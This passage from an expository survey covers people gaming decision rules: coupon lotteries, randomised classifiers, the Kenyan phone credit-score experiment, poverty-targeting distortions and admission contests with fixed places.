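The optimal rule is not stable. At p = 0.75 there are fewer imitators, so the estimated effect for full carts rises to $1.36. A shop that retrained on those data would go back to p = 1 and lose 8 cents per customer. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) finds a similar pattern for scoring rules, where the best policy a designer can commit to relies less on the manipulable data than the stable policy does.

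Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, including that the loss is strongly convex. The coupon problem doesn't meet that condition, because profit is linear in p when behaviour is held fixed. Retraining therefore moves p to 0 or 1 unless profit is the same for every p.

Settling for a stable rule still has practical advantages. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is easier to certify and that the main methods for reaching it require only retraining. In Munro's example, the stable rule costs the shop 1.4% of its profit, which may be less than it would spend looking for a better rule.

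### How much a lottery can gain

The gain of eight cents per customer is small, but its size depends on how readily always-buyers imitate. The next table changes only the highest cost of waiting in Munro's example. With no coupons, the shop earns $5.

| Highest waiting cost | Always-buyers who wait if p = 1 | Profit at p = 1 | Best p | Profit at best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $4.375 | 0.375 | $5.352 |
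| $10 | 50% | $5.625 | 0.75 | $5.703 |
| $15 | 33% | $6.042 | 1 | $6.042 |

In this model, if waiting is little trouble for always-buyers, a guaranteed coupon is worse for the shop than no coupon, and only a lottery makes targeting profitable. A lottery helps only if more than 37.5% of always-buyers would wait for a guaranteed coupon. If fewer would, the shop should send a coupon to every customer with a full cart.

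The Alibaba trial gives little support for Munro's suggestion that Alibaba might have earned more by sending coupons to 80% of eligible customers. The trial found a tiny rise in cart use, which gives no sign of a response as large as the model requires, although it does not measure how many always-buyers imitate.

"Best" here also means best for the shop. Munro puts customers' average benefit, after the cost of waiting, at $2.50 under the certain coupon and $1.875 under the lottery, though the model's assumptions imply about $1.76 for the lottery. With either lottery figure, customers lose at least eight times as much as the shop gains. A public agency that cared about applicants' welfare would have to count those losses in the outcome it maximises, and might then prefer the certain coupon.

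### Planning for the worst case

A cautious planner might instead choose the rule with the best outcome under the least favourable behaviour. In one version, Munro takes the worst case over every pattern of behaviour that some rule could produce. If strategic responses can change the size of each group's CATE but never its sign, this worst-case rule always treats the groups with a positive CATE and never treats the others.

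In the original coupon example, half of the always-buyers wait in the worst case. If that share stayed the same for every p, profit would be 5 + 0.625p, and the shop would choose p = 1. But this calculation leaves out the fact that fewer people imitate when p is lower. The worst-case rule earns $5.625, whereas the shop could have earned $5.703 with a lower p.

The shop loses more from this mistake when waiting costs at most $5. All the always-buyers might then wait, so the worst-case effect for full carts is negative. The cautious shop sends no coupons and earns $5, compared with $5.35 under the best lottery. Munro allows that some worst-case reasoning could help if people behave differently once the rule is in use than they did when the planner measured their responses.

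### Lotteries and stricter cutoffs

Under Bong's result, a lottery is unnecessary if the score is continuous and everyone has the same costs. Raising the cutoff by the manipulation buffer then restores the ideal allocation, and no lottery can give a higher average gain from treatment. The cutoff can't be raised this way if the score has a maximum. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with two possible scores. Half the people are unqualified and score 1, and half are qualified and score 2. Moving from 1 to 2 costs half the value of acceptance. Any fixed rule ends up accepting everyone or no one, so it is right 50% of the time. A rule that accepts everyone who scores 2 and, by lottery, half of those who score 1 gives nobody a reason to move, and it is right 75% of the time.

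Lotteries can also help when a stricter cutoff is available but takes a lot of effort to meet. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, scores run from 1 to 100, people with 50 or more are qualified, and raising a score by one point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. A cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, but people who start at 50 and 51 have to raise their scores, which takes effort equal to two thirds and one third of that value. With one person at each score, their combined effort equals the full value of one acceptance.

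Now suppose the rule accepts everyone at 51 or above, two thirds of those at 50 and one third of those at 49. Nobody gains by climbing. The expected number of wrong decisions is two thirds, so the lottery does better than the cutoff if a wrong decision counts as much as an acceptance is worth, but worse if only accuracy matters. Braverman and Garg prove more generally that, when the effort of qualified people counts as a loss and the effort needed to climb satisfies some mild conditions, there is a best rule under which nobody changes anything.

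Another reason to randomise is that people differ in how hard they find it to change their behaviour. Munro simulated a shop that observed a continuous measure of cart behaviour, which some always-buyers found much harder to change than others. The shop had to choose an S-shaped curve linking this measure to the probability of a coupon. If nobody responded, the best curve was almost a vertical step and earned $5.72 per customer. Once always-buyers responded, the same curve earned $5.49, while the best curve given their response sloped more gently and earned $5.55. The shop could also have chosen a steep curve with a stricter cutoff, so the gain did not come merely from correcting a cutoff that was too low.

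Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to randomising between whole rules. The best lottery over rules is never worse than the best single rule, since it can put all its weight on that rule. They argue that it is strictly better if the best single rule makes some errors and another rule is equally good but requires a different response. For example, two rules might rely on different covariates, and gaming both would be harder than gaming one. Their proof assumes that people's responses to a rule make it less accurate. This need not be true of a raised cutoff, which qualified people have to raise their covariates to meet, so the strict gain needs a further condition.

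### Keeping the promise

The lottery works only if people believe the shop will go through with it. Once always-buyers have decided whether to wait, the shop would earn more by sending a coupon to every full cart. In the original example, its profit for that round would rise from $5.70 to $5.94. If customers then expect a coupon every time, the shop earns 8 cents less per round than it would with the lottery, which cancels the gain after three rounds. A shop that expects to deal with the same customers for years therefore has a reason to keep its word, but one running a single promotion does not.

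Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this problem for classification. Whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the decision maker can do better by abandoning it after people have responded. In the coupon example, the shop would gain by changing its lottery after customers have responded unless the average effect among full carts is exactly zero. When waiting costs at most $5, the average effect is zero at p = 0.75, but then the coupons add nothing and the shop earns the same $5 as it would without them.

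Competition makes it harder to commit to a lottery. A single college has little influence on how applicants prepare, so it bears the drawbacks of its own lottery while other colleges get most of the benefit. Braverman and Garg suggest limiting what the decision maker can see, which may be easier to enforce than a promise to ignore information. Suppose the shop's system randomly recorded three in four full carts as full and the rest as empty. Customers would face the same odds as under the best lottery, and the shop would have no reason to depart from its rule of sending a coupon to every cart recorded as full.

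### Treating equal cases unequally

Under a lottery, one customer gets a coupon and another who behaved the same way does not. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features, and Geary and Gouk expect regulation to limit the use of randomised classifiers.

One philosophical argument for lotteries fits this use poorly. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on John Broome's view that when there is not enough of a good for everyone with a claim to it, giving each of them a chance respects the claims of those who miss out. Coupons are not scarce in this sense, because the shop could send one to everyone with a full cart. It denies coupons to some reluctant buyers to discourage always-buyers, and a reluctant buyer could reasonably object to losing out because of what other people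 might do.

An absolute ban on unequal treatment also has drawbacks. *Utilitarianism and Horizontal Equity* (Stiglitz, 1982) derives conditions under which a government maximising total welfare should impose random taxes on otherwise identical people. It also shows that insisting on equal treatment can rule out Pareto efficient outcomes. This argument does not justify the coupon lottery, because customers are worse off on average under the lottery than with the certain coupon.

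### People who misjudge the odds

A lottery deters imitation only if people notice that it lowers their chances of treatment. Among other types, Munro considers people who respond as though qualifying guaranteed the treatment. If all always-buyers in the original example did this, half of them would wait whatever the value of p, so the shop should choose p = 1. People who dislike uncertainty are easier to deter, because a chance of a coupon is worth less to them than the average value of that chance.

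Munro's theorem also requires the overall distribution of covariates and treatment effects to change smoothly with the rule. This can hold even when individual behaviour jumps. Each always-buyer either waits or does not, but their costs differ, so the share who wait changes gradually with the rule.

Smoothness fails if everyone's behaviour jumps at the same point. In Munro's counterexample, people ignore the treatment unless their chance of getting it exceeds 50%, and then value it as if it were certain. They can show A, which is free but never leads to treatment, or B, which costs each person something between zero and the value of the treatment. Everyone switches from A to B when the chance of treatment for showing B rises past 50%, so the rate of change that the theorem relies on does not exist there.

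A lottery can still be the best rule in such a case. If the always-buyers in the coupon example behaved this way, none of them would wait at p = 0.5, and the shop would earn $5.94. At any higher p, half of them would wait and profit would be at most $5.625. The shop could find this lottery by trying different values of p, but not by looking for the point where the direct and strategic terms cancel.

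## What an ordinary trial misses, and how far people adjust in the field

To choose the right coupon lottery, a shop needs to know how many more always-buyers will wait as the odds of a coupon rise. Companies usually evaluate a coupon by sending it to a random half of their customers and comparing what the two halves buy. This kind of randomised trial measures the coupon's effect on people who have no reason to change their behaviour to get it.

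### Why the trial's forecast is too high

Suppose the shop in Munro's coupon example runs such a trial, giving each customer a 50% chance of a coupon whatever they do with their cart. Waiting doesn't improve anyone's odds, so always-buyers pay at once and only reluctant buyers have full carts. The shop finds that a coupon earns an average of $3.75 from a customer with a full cart and loses $5 on a customer who pays at once. Both figures are correct for the people in the trial, and a larger sample would only make them more precise.

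Following Manski's rule, the shop then sends a coupon to every full cart and to nobody else. It expects always-buyers, who are half of its customers, to bring in $10 each, and reluctant buyers to bring in $3.75 each:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.75 = $6.875 per customer

Once customers know the rule, half of the always-buyers wait. Those who wait make up a quarter of all customers, and each costs the shop $5, so profit per customer is $5.625, which is $1.25 below the forecast. The shop would earn $5 per customer with no coupons, so it gains $0.625, a third of the $1.875 it expected.

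The error would be worse if waiting cost always-buyers at most $5. The trial would give the same estimates and forecast, because nobody waits during the trial. But once the shop announced the rule, all the always-buyers would wait, and profit would be $4.375, less than the shop earns without coupons. The shop therefore cannot tell from the trial whether the coupon will make or lose money.

The shop might instead randomise only among full carts, so that waiting does bring a 50% chance of a coupon. In the original example, a quarter of always-buyers would then wait, and the measured effect for full carts would fall to $2. A forecast from this trial for a guaranteed coupon would be $6.25, which is still too high, though by half as much. The shop has learned how customers behave at odds of 50%, but it has to try more than one set of odds to learn how their behaviour changes with the odds.

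### Varying the whole rule

Munro's remedy is a sequential experiment. In each round, the shop announces one rule for everyone, waits for customers to respond, and records the average profit. It then uses all the results so far to choose the next rule. The shop doesn't have to estimate who is imitating whom, because the recorded profit already includes the effect of any imitation.

The search uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the highest point of an unknown function from a small number of noisy measurements. The shop starts with a broad prior belief about how profit might vary with the rule, and updates it after each round. At any stage it has an estimate μ(π) of the profit from each rule and a standard deviation σ(π) for its uncertainty, which is small near rules it has tried and large elsewhere. The next rule is the one that maximises

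μ(π) + √α · σ(π)

where a larger α makes the shop more willing to explore. Suppose it has tried coupon odds of 50% and 100% and earned about $5.625 each time. The untested odds in between are then a promising place to look, and a round at 75% would bring in about $5.70. Methods that simply follow the slope uphill might need fewer rounds, but profit can have several peaks when people respond strategically, and such a method could stop at the wrong one.

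Under suitable conditions, the average shortfall from the best rule shrinks towards zero, and the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than the order of √(T · (log T)^(d+1)), where d is the number of covariate values. In practice, d can be large. A shop that records ten yes-or-no facts about each customer has 1,024 possible groups, each with its own probability to set, so it would have to restrict the search to a simple family of rules, such as an S-shaped curve with two parameters.

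Munro assumes no particular form for people's costs or preferences, but does assume that profit varies smoothly with the rule, that people think only about the current round, and that they have finished learning the rule before the shop measures outcomes. Everyone in a round therefore faces the same rule, because customers can hardly learn from one another if each faces different odds. But this means the shop compares rules across time, so a rule that happens to be in force before Christmas will look better than it is. The shop could avoid this by testing different rules at the same time on separate clusters of customers, provided that word of a rule does not spread between clusters.

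Each change of rule also takes engineering work, customers need time to adjust, and the shop loses money while it tries poor rules. With the sales figures in the coupon example, the shop would need about 29,000 customers in each of two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting the eight-cent difference between odds of 75% and 100%, at the usual 5% significance level. A shop too small to detect that difference loses little by ignoring it, but the same calculation applies to public programmes, where the differences may matter more.

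### A survey with a bonus

Munro also used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to run a small test of whether people respond to such incentives. A four-question survey went out in two waves, and the analysis uses the first 316 responses to each. One question asked people how much they liked maths. The last, which was optional, asked them to solve 2x² − 5x = 3. Everyone earned $0.10 for the other three questions, and in the second wave a correct solution also earned a $1 bonus.

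| Share answering the equation correctly | No bonus | $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 41% | 60% |
| People who like maths | 56% | 72% |
| People who do not | 29% | 48% |

The overall rise of 19 points is about five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the waves ran one after the other, without random assignment. The share who said they liked maths also rose, from 43% to 49%. That change could be due to chance, and it would have raised the share of correct answers by less than two points. The second group may have differed in other ways the survey did not measure, such as skill at algebra.

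People may also answer correctly because the dollar bonus led them to work through the equation, which is effort rather than deceit. If the planner wanted to find people who can solve such equations, the bonus might even help, because capable people would have less reason to skip the question. The bonus does harm only if it makes the answer a less reliable sign of something else the planner wants to know, such as whether people like maths.

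The survey shows that a bonus can move a covariate, but it is inconclusive on whether the bonus makes targeting worse. Among people who answered correctly, 59% liked maths in each wave. The figures in the table imply that this share would have fallen from about 62% to 56% if the two waves had contained the same mix of people. The rise in correct answers was three points larger among people who disliked maths, but the standard error of that difference is more than seven points.

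Munro then used these answers to build a simulated population to test the sequential experiment. In the simulation, the planner gains 5 from treating someone who likes maths and loses 6 from treating anyone else, and the best rule treats 66% of those who answer correctly. With 2,000 people a round, the search quickly came close to that rule. The full simulation ran for 500 rounds, or a million responses, and assumed that people understood every new rule at once. It tests the search method, but the behaviour it relies on is uncertain because one of the two estimated cost parameters is 3.30 with a standard error of 2.30.

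### Measuring the cost of manipulation in Kenya

The most detailed field evidence comes from Kenya, where lenders use phone apps that record how applicants use their phones and turn the data into a credit score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built a similar app and recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people according to characteristics, such as income, that it predicted from their phone use. The app makes predictions rather than choosing treatments, but people have the same kind of reason to change their behaviour.

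The researchers wanted to know in advance how people would respond to a rule that nobody had yet used. They assumed that moving a behaviour from its natural level x₀ to x costs ½c(x − x₀)², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If the rule pays β for each unit of the behaviour, the best response is

x = x₀ + β/c

because at that point one more unit would cost as much as it pays. An experimenter can therefore find c by offering a known β and seeing how far the behaviour moves.

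Participants spent their first week without incentives, which gave a baseline for each person. In later weeks the app randomly assigned some of them a "simple challenge", such as earning 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, while others had another week without incentives. Each behaviour had six possible incentives, two of which were deductions from a base payment, according to an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). Participants had to opt in before they saw the week's challenge. This limited selective dropout but did not rule it out, because someone who disliked their challenge could still fail to upload their data.

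Some behaviours changed much more than others. Paying one cent per text raised the number sent by about 24 a week, though with a standard error of 16. Paying one cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. In the fitted model, outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

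These differences between people do most of the damage. If a rule penalises texts and everyone sends ten fewer, the designer can correct for it by changing the constant in the formula. If some people send twenty fewer and others none, the number of texts becomes a poorer guide to income. Björkegren and colleagues therefore choose the constant α and the weights β to minimise the average over people of

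[ y − α − β · (x₀ + β/c) ]²

where y is the characteristic that the payment should match and c varies from person to person. Ordinary regression leaves out the term β/c. The corrected formula, which they call strategy-robust, usually puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change, unless the people who change them most are also the ones the designer wants to find.

The standard formula for income paid 0.6 cents for each call made, deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent, and paid a little for each text received. The robust formula kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.1 cents. It dropped the payment for texts received and put some weight on evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

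### What happened when the formulas paid out

In the last eight weeks, participants received "complex challenges", such as a chance to earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that they were high earners. The app randomly selected the standard or the robust formula, and whether participants saw only the goal or the full formula with an earnings calculator. The table gives the typical error in payments (root mean squared error) across all the characteristics tested.

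| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| No incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants did not see the formula, it made little difference which one the app used. Showing them the standard formula raised its error by 23%. The robust formula, when shown, had an error only 9% above that of the hidden standard formula. Among participants who saw the formula, the error was 51 cents (11%) lower with the robust one, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was 19 cents and could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for the robust formula comes from the pooled results.

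Some features of the design probably favoured the robust formula. Björkegren and colleagues chose which characteristics to test partly by whether the two formulas differed enough, and they acknowledge that the selection may not be representative. The participants were also unusually well prepared. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), the team used focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with every participant at enrolment. They wanted to mimic what people might discover over a longer period, so the results may overstate how quickly ordinary borrowers would adapt.

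The Kenyan method measures each behaviour separately and combines the results in a model, so it can predict the response to a formula before anyone uses it. It can also give different people different rules in the same week, since the app tells each person their own. But its forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the costs, and it treats every change as gaming. Munro's sequential experiment makes neither assumption, but it has to try out each candidate rule on real customers.

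Experiments on each behaviour are expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, including academics, research staff and Mechanical Turk workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to incentives. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that a formula for income based on the guesses would achieve about four fifths of the robust formula's improvement over the standard one. For intelligence, the guesses brought no improvement. Both results come from simulations, and nobody has paid people under a formula of this kind.

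Many companies retrain their formula on new data as behaviour changes. In simulations with the Kenyan cost estimates, the retrained formula performed almost as well as the robust one after about four rounds, then got worse. The formula for intelligence eventually performed worse than it had before any retraining.

### Indonesia, Colombia and Alibaba

Poverty programmes often have to judge need from what officials can see, because many poor households have no formal record of income. In *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2018), Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and Sudarno Sumarto report that a nationwide experiment on such a test in Indonesia found little distortion. There was some response, though. Björkegren and colleagues report that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report their televisions by 16% in a follow-up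 survey.

The two findings are compatible. A household can keep its television and hide it from a surveyor, so a fall in reported ownership does not by itself show that anyone bought fewer televisions. Hiding televisions can still make targeting less accurate, because a household that hides its television looks poorer than an equally well-off one that reports its own.

The response was larger in Colombia, where Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) studied eligibility scores after local officials learned the formula. Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people hiding assets and even "borrowing and lending children" to look needier.

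Customers in the Alibaba trial, at the other extreme, hardly changed how they used their carts. The results from these settings are not directly comparable because the outcomes are as different as cart use, payment errors and a share of a budget. But differences between the settings suggest why some responses are large and others hardly noticeable.

| Setting | What people knew | What they had to do | Measured response |
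|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, formula shown | The exact formula | Change how they used their phones | Payment errors up 23% |
| Indonesia | That a census had asked about televisions | Deny owning one | Ownership under-reported by 16% |
| Colombia | Local officials knew the formula | Change or misreport a household's circumstances | Worth 7% of a national budget |
| Alibaba | A pattern they might have noticed | Leave goods in the cart for a day | Cart use up 0.41% |

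### Why some responses are larger

The best evidence is on the effect of knowing the formula, because the Kenyan app experiment randomly varied whether participants saw it while keeping the goals and possible rewards the same. When participants saw the formula, 75% of the estimated effects on their behavior were in the rewarded direction, compared with 38% when they saw only the goal. People told to look like high earners seem to have had little idea how high earners use their phones. In the income challenge, those who didn't see the formula made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although the formula rewarded more calls and fewer texts. These changes were small enough to be due to chance.

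Keeping a rule secret protects it only until someone has a strong enough reason to work it out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent several months studying a digital lender's approvals, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Few borrowers would do this for a loan of about $5, but one person who works out the formula can exploit it many times.

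In the Kenyan experiment, the same people could change some behaviours much more easily than others, which explains differences in how far they adjusted each one. Across countries, the effect of effort is harder to separate from other factors. Denying that one owns a television takes no effort, yet most Indonesian owners apparently still reported theirs. They may have feared detection, disliked lying or doubted that the answer would matter. A model that counts only effort would predict far more lying.

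Who can act on the rule also matters. A household can change only its own score, but an official who knows the formula can influence the scores of many households. Camacho and Conover's result concerns disclosure to officials, so it doesn't measure what families do when they learn a formula themselves. Adding more indicators of poverty would normally make a score more accurate, but work by Paul Niehaus and others in 2013, which Björkegren and colleagues summarise, found that it can make targeting worse when officials are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

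### Do people best-respond?

The Kenyan data support some of the assumptions behind these models. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply. For formulas that participants could see, the model ranked the errors better than a forecast that assumed no change in behaviour, but only when it allowed for differences between people that the researchers could not explain.

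The model was much less accurate about how much the error would grow. It forecast that showing participants the standard formula would raise the typical error from $3.66 to $7.78. The error rose to $4.64, which is less than a quarter of the predicted increase. For the robust formula, the forecast was $4.02 and the actual error was $4.13. The forecast for the standard formula depends heavily on how much unexplained variation the researchers allowed for, which was partly a matter of judgement. Payments were also capped at 1,000 shillings, which may have limited how far people adjusted their behaviour.

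Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, argue that such errors are to be expected because people do not weigh costs and benefits as the standard models assume. They cite two 2025 studies, by Ebrahimi and others and by Xie and others, as evidence that people's manipulation departs substantially from the rational model. Their framework draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological account of choice, in which people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give too much weight to small probabilities.

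If people give more weight to the burden of manipulation than the model assumes, some will not try to reach a cutoff that would be worth reaching. A designer who has raised the cutoff to offset manipulation will then turn away people who should qualify, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence. In Bong's model, for example, people who give the burden twice as much weight have a manipulation buffer of 0.64 instead of 0.90. A cutoff of 0.90 would then work like a cutoff of 0.26, and people who would gain less than 0.26 from treatment would miss out.

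The opposite error, under-defence, occurs when people manipulate more than the model predicts. The paper's example is a person who overshoots the cutoff, but with a single cutoff, overshooting doesn't change the decision for someone who would have reached it anyway. The designer loses accuracy only if people reach the cutoff from further below it than the model predicts, perhaps because they overestimate their chances of success.

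Lv and colleagues tested their framework on synthetic and existing datasets, so their results bear on how much such biases would matter if people had them, not on how common the biases are. In the Kenyan experiment, participants responded less to deductions than to rewards, although loss aversion would suggest a stronger response to deductions if they saw them as losses. The design may explain this, since payments never fell below 50 shillings and someone already at that floor had nothing more to lose.

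People may also get better at manipulation with time. Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mobarak (2019) studied a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile. As Björkegren and colleagues describe the study, heavier enforcement could teach vendors how inspectors operated, and the vendors then became better at evading them. A trial that ends after a few weeks would miss this, as would a sequential experiment that moved to the next rule before people had finished learning the last one.

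## Competition for a fixed number of places

A college with 300 places and 1,000 applicants admits 300 people however hard they all work. Such a fixed limit on the share of people the decision maker can treat is called a capacity constraint. If one applicant's extra preparation raises their own chance of a place by five percentage points, the other 999 applicants' chances fall by five percentage points in total. The loss to each is too small to notice, but when everyone does extra preparation, the score needed for a place goes up.

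With a fixed number of places, the decision maker also can't set the cutoff directly. In Bong's model, where places are unlimited, the decision maker can respond to gaming by raising the cutoff. A college that must fill exactly 300 places can't do this, because the cutoff is the 300th-highest score. The college chooses how to score applicants, and their behaviour then determines the cutoff.

### A cutoff that moves from year to year

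Roshni Sahoo and Stefan Wager model this process in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*. Each applicant has raw covariates Z, such as the test scores and grades they would get without special effort, and a personal cost function c for changing them. The college announces weights β that turn covariates into a score, and it keeps those weights fixed. It has places for a share 1 − q of applicants. Each year then runs as follows:

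1. New applicants learn the weights and last year's cutoff, s.
2. Each applicant aims for covariates x, at a cost of c(x − Z).
3. Luck adds normally distributed noise to the result, since nobody fully controls an exam mark.
4. The college scores everyone and sets this year's cutoff so that a share q of applicants fall below it.

If a place is worth 1 and the noise in the score has standard deviation σ, an applicant in step 2 maximises

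1 − Φ( (s − β·x) / σ ) − c(x − Z)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The first two terms give the chance of beating last year's cutoff, and the last is the cost of trying.

When everyone responds to a cutoff s, the resulting cutoff is Q(s). An equilibrium cutoff is one where s = Q(s). Sahoo and Wager judge a set of weights by the outcomes at its equilibrium cutoff, since a college can't rewrite its criteria every year.

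They cite John Bound, Brad Hershbein and Bridget Terry Long (2009), who found that as American admissions tightened between 1986 and 2003, the 75th-percentile maths SAT score of accepted students rose steadily at the top 20 public universities, private colleges and liberal arts colleges. The model would produce such a rise, but a growing number of applicants per place would also produce one.

### A worked example

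Suppose there is one covariate, everyone's raw score is 0, raising it by e reduces the applicant's payoff by g·e², the noise is standard normal, and there are places for 30% of applicants. If nobody made any effort, the cutoff would be 0.524, because the noise exceeds that value 30% of the time.

Faced with a cutoff of s, an applicant raises their score until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to their chance:

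φ(s − e) = 2g·e

where φ is the standard normal density. If everyone has g = 1, they all choose the same e, and filling 30% of the places requires

s = e + 0.524

Substituting the second equation into the first gives φ(0.524) = 2e, so e = 0.348/2 = 0.174 and the cutoff is 0.698. Everyone's chance is still 30%, but effort now reduces each applicant's payoff by 0.030, a tenth of what that chance is worth. If only one applicant made no effort, their chance would fall to 24.3% and their payoff would be 0.243, less than the 0.270 they would get by making the effort.

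The cutoff settles quickly. If it starts at 0.524, it rises to 0.713 the next year, then goes to 0.697 and then 0.698. It overshoots at first because applicants aim at a cutoff that is about to rise.

Now suppose half the applicants have g = 0.5, perhaps because they can afford tutoring. Write e₁ for their effort and e₂ for everyone else's. The equilibrium solves three equations:

φ(s − e₁) = e₁

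φ(s − e₂) = 2e₂

½ · [1 − Φ(s − e₁)] + ½ · [1 − Φ(s − e₂)] = 0.30

The table compares the result with the cases where everyone has the same costs. Costs are given as percentages of the value of a place.

| Applicants | Cutoff | Effort | Chance of a place | Cost of effort | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with g = 1 | 0.698 | 0.174 | 30.0% | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Mixed: those with g = 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 33.5% | 6.6 | 26.8 |
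| Mixed: those with g = 1 | 0.791 | 0.164 | 26.5% | 2.7 | 23.8 |
| All with g = 0.5 | 0.872 | 0.348 | 30.0% | 6.0 | 24.0 |

In the mixed case, the tutored applicants take places from the others, but they put in so much more effort that they end up slightly worse off than when nobody had a tutor. The untutored applicants try a little less than before, because they are further below the cutoff and extra effort is less likely to get them a place. An untutored applicant would need a raw score 0.18 higher to have the same chance as a tutored one. If everyone gets a tutor, effort and total cost both double, and nobody's chances improve.

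### When the cutoff does not settle

Sahoo and Wager prove that a unique equilibrium exists if the scores are noisy enough. Let α be a lower limit, across all applicants, on how fast the marginal cost of effort rises. In the example, α is 2g for the applicants with the lowest g. Under some technical assumptions, there is exactly one equilibrium cutoff if

σ² > 1 / (α · √(2πe))

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. If σ² is more than twice that bound, the cutoff also converges to the equilibrium from any starting point. With g = 1 for everyone, the two conditions require a standard deviation above about 0.35 and 0.49, respectively. The convergence condition is sufficient but not necessary.

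Noise makes applicants respond gradually. Without noise, as in Bong's model, an applicant does either just enough to reach the cutoff or nothing, so if many applicants give up at the same point, the cutoff collapses.

In the example with g = 1, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25. At an equilibrium, everyone would have to raise their score by 0.695, at a cost of 0.48, for a 30% chance of a place worth 1, so they would rather do nothing. But if nobody tries, the cutoff falls to about 0.13, and trying is then well worth the cost. The cutoff settles into a three-year cycle of 0.14, 0.55 and 0.82. When applicants see a cutoff of 0.82, they stop trying, and the cutoff returns to 0.14.

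When the standard deviation is 0.4, which lies between the two bounds, there is an equilibrium at 0.644, but the cutoff alternates between about 0.49 and 0.71 instead of settling there.

These results are for an unlimited number of applicants. With a finite number, the cutoff keeps moving because each year's applicants are a new sample. In the original example, it would typically differ from the equilibrium by about 0.04 with 1,000 applicants a year and by about 0.004 with 100,000. Sahoo and Wager prove that if the convergence condition holds and there are enough applicants, the cutoff eventually stays close to the equilibrium with high probability.

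### Equal ability to adjust preserves the order

Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, study a contest without noise in which everyone faces the same cost of effort. A school ranks applicants by a score that is the product of a skill term and an effort term, and announces the chance of admission for each rank. They prove that all applicants end up with the chance attached to their original rank. A more skilled applicant can match any score with less effort, so nobody overtakes an applicant whose original rank carried a higher chance of admission.

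Unlike a strategic classifier, the school therefore doesn't need to correct its ranking for effort. But applicants still have to make the effort to keep their places. Liu and colleagues compare this to a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Each admitted applicant has to score just high enough that lower-ranked applicants wouldn't find it worthwhile to catch up.

The paper's example functions show how costly this can be. An applicant at rank θ, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, who makes effort e scores 2θ√e at a cost of e². Suppose a place is worth 1 and the school takes the top 20%. The best rejected applicants, just below θ = 0.8, would accept a cost up to the full value of a place to get in, which would give them a score of 1.6. Everyone admitted must therefore score 1.6, which costs the top applicant 41% of the value of a place and the last one admitted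 all of it.

The school could instead hold a lottery among a larger group of high-ranking applicants. The table applies the same functions to three policies that each admit 20% of applicants.

| Who has a chance | Chance each | Share of the places' value spent on effort | Average score of those admitted | Average score of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 100% | 65% | 1.60 | 0.32 |
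| Top 40% | 50% | 39% | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Everyone | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues prove in general that applicants as a group do best under the pure lottery. Scores are zero under that lottery only because these functions equal zero without effort, whatever the applicant's skill. A school that cares about the scores of those it admits prefers the strict cutoff to any lottery of this kind. The average score of all applicants is highest somewhere between the pure lottery and the strict cutoff, because a lottery gives more people a reason to work but weakens that reason for each of them.

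Some randomness in admissions can help even a school that cares only about the people it admits. Under a strict cutoff, an exceptionally skilled applicant can get in with little effort. If the school instead offers a high chance of admission to a top tier and a lower chance to a second tier, the best applicants have to work to stay in the top tier. Liu and colleagues show that such a policy can beat the strict cutoff when a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest.

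### How much of the effort is wasted

Whether this effort is wasted depends on how applicants prepare. Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, describe cram schools in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, where students learn by rote and practise strategies for a specific test. They think such preparation is far less likely than ordinary schooling to build productive skills. It is also hard to ban. When South Korea made cram schools close at 10 p.m., some moved into residential buildings or blacked out their windows.

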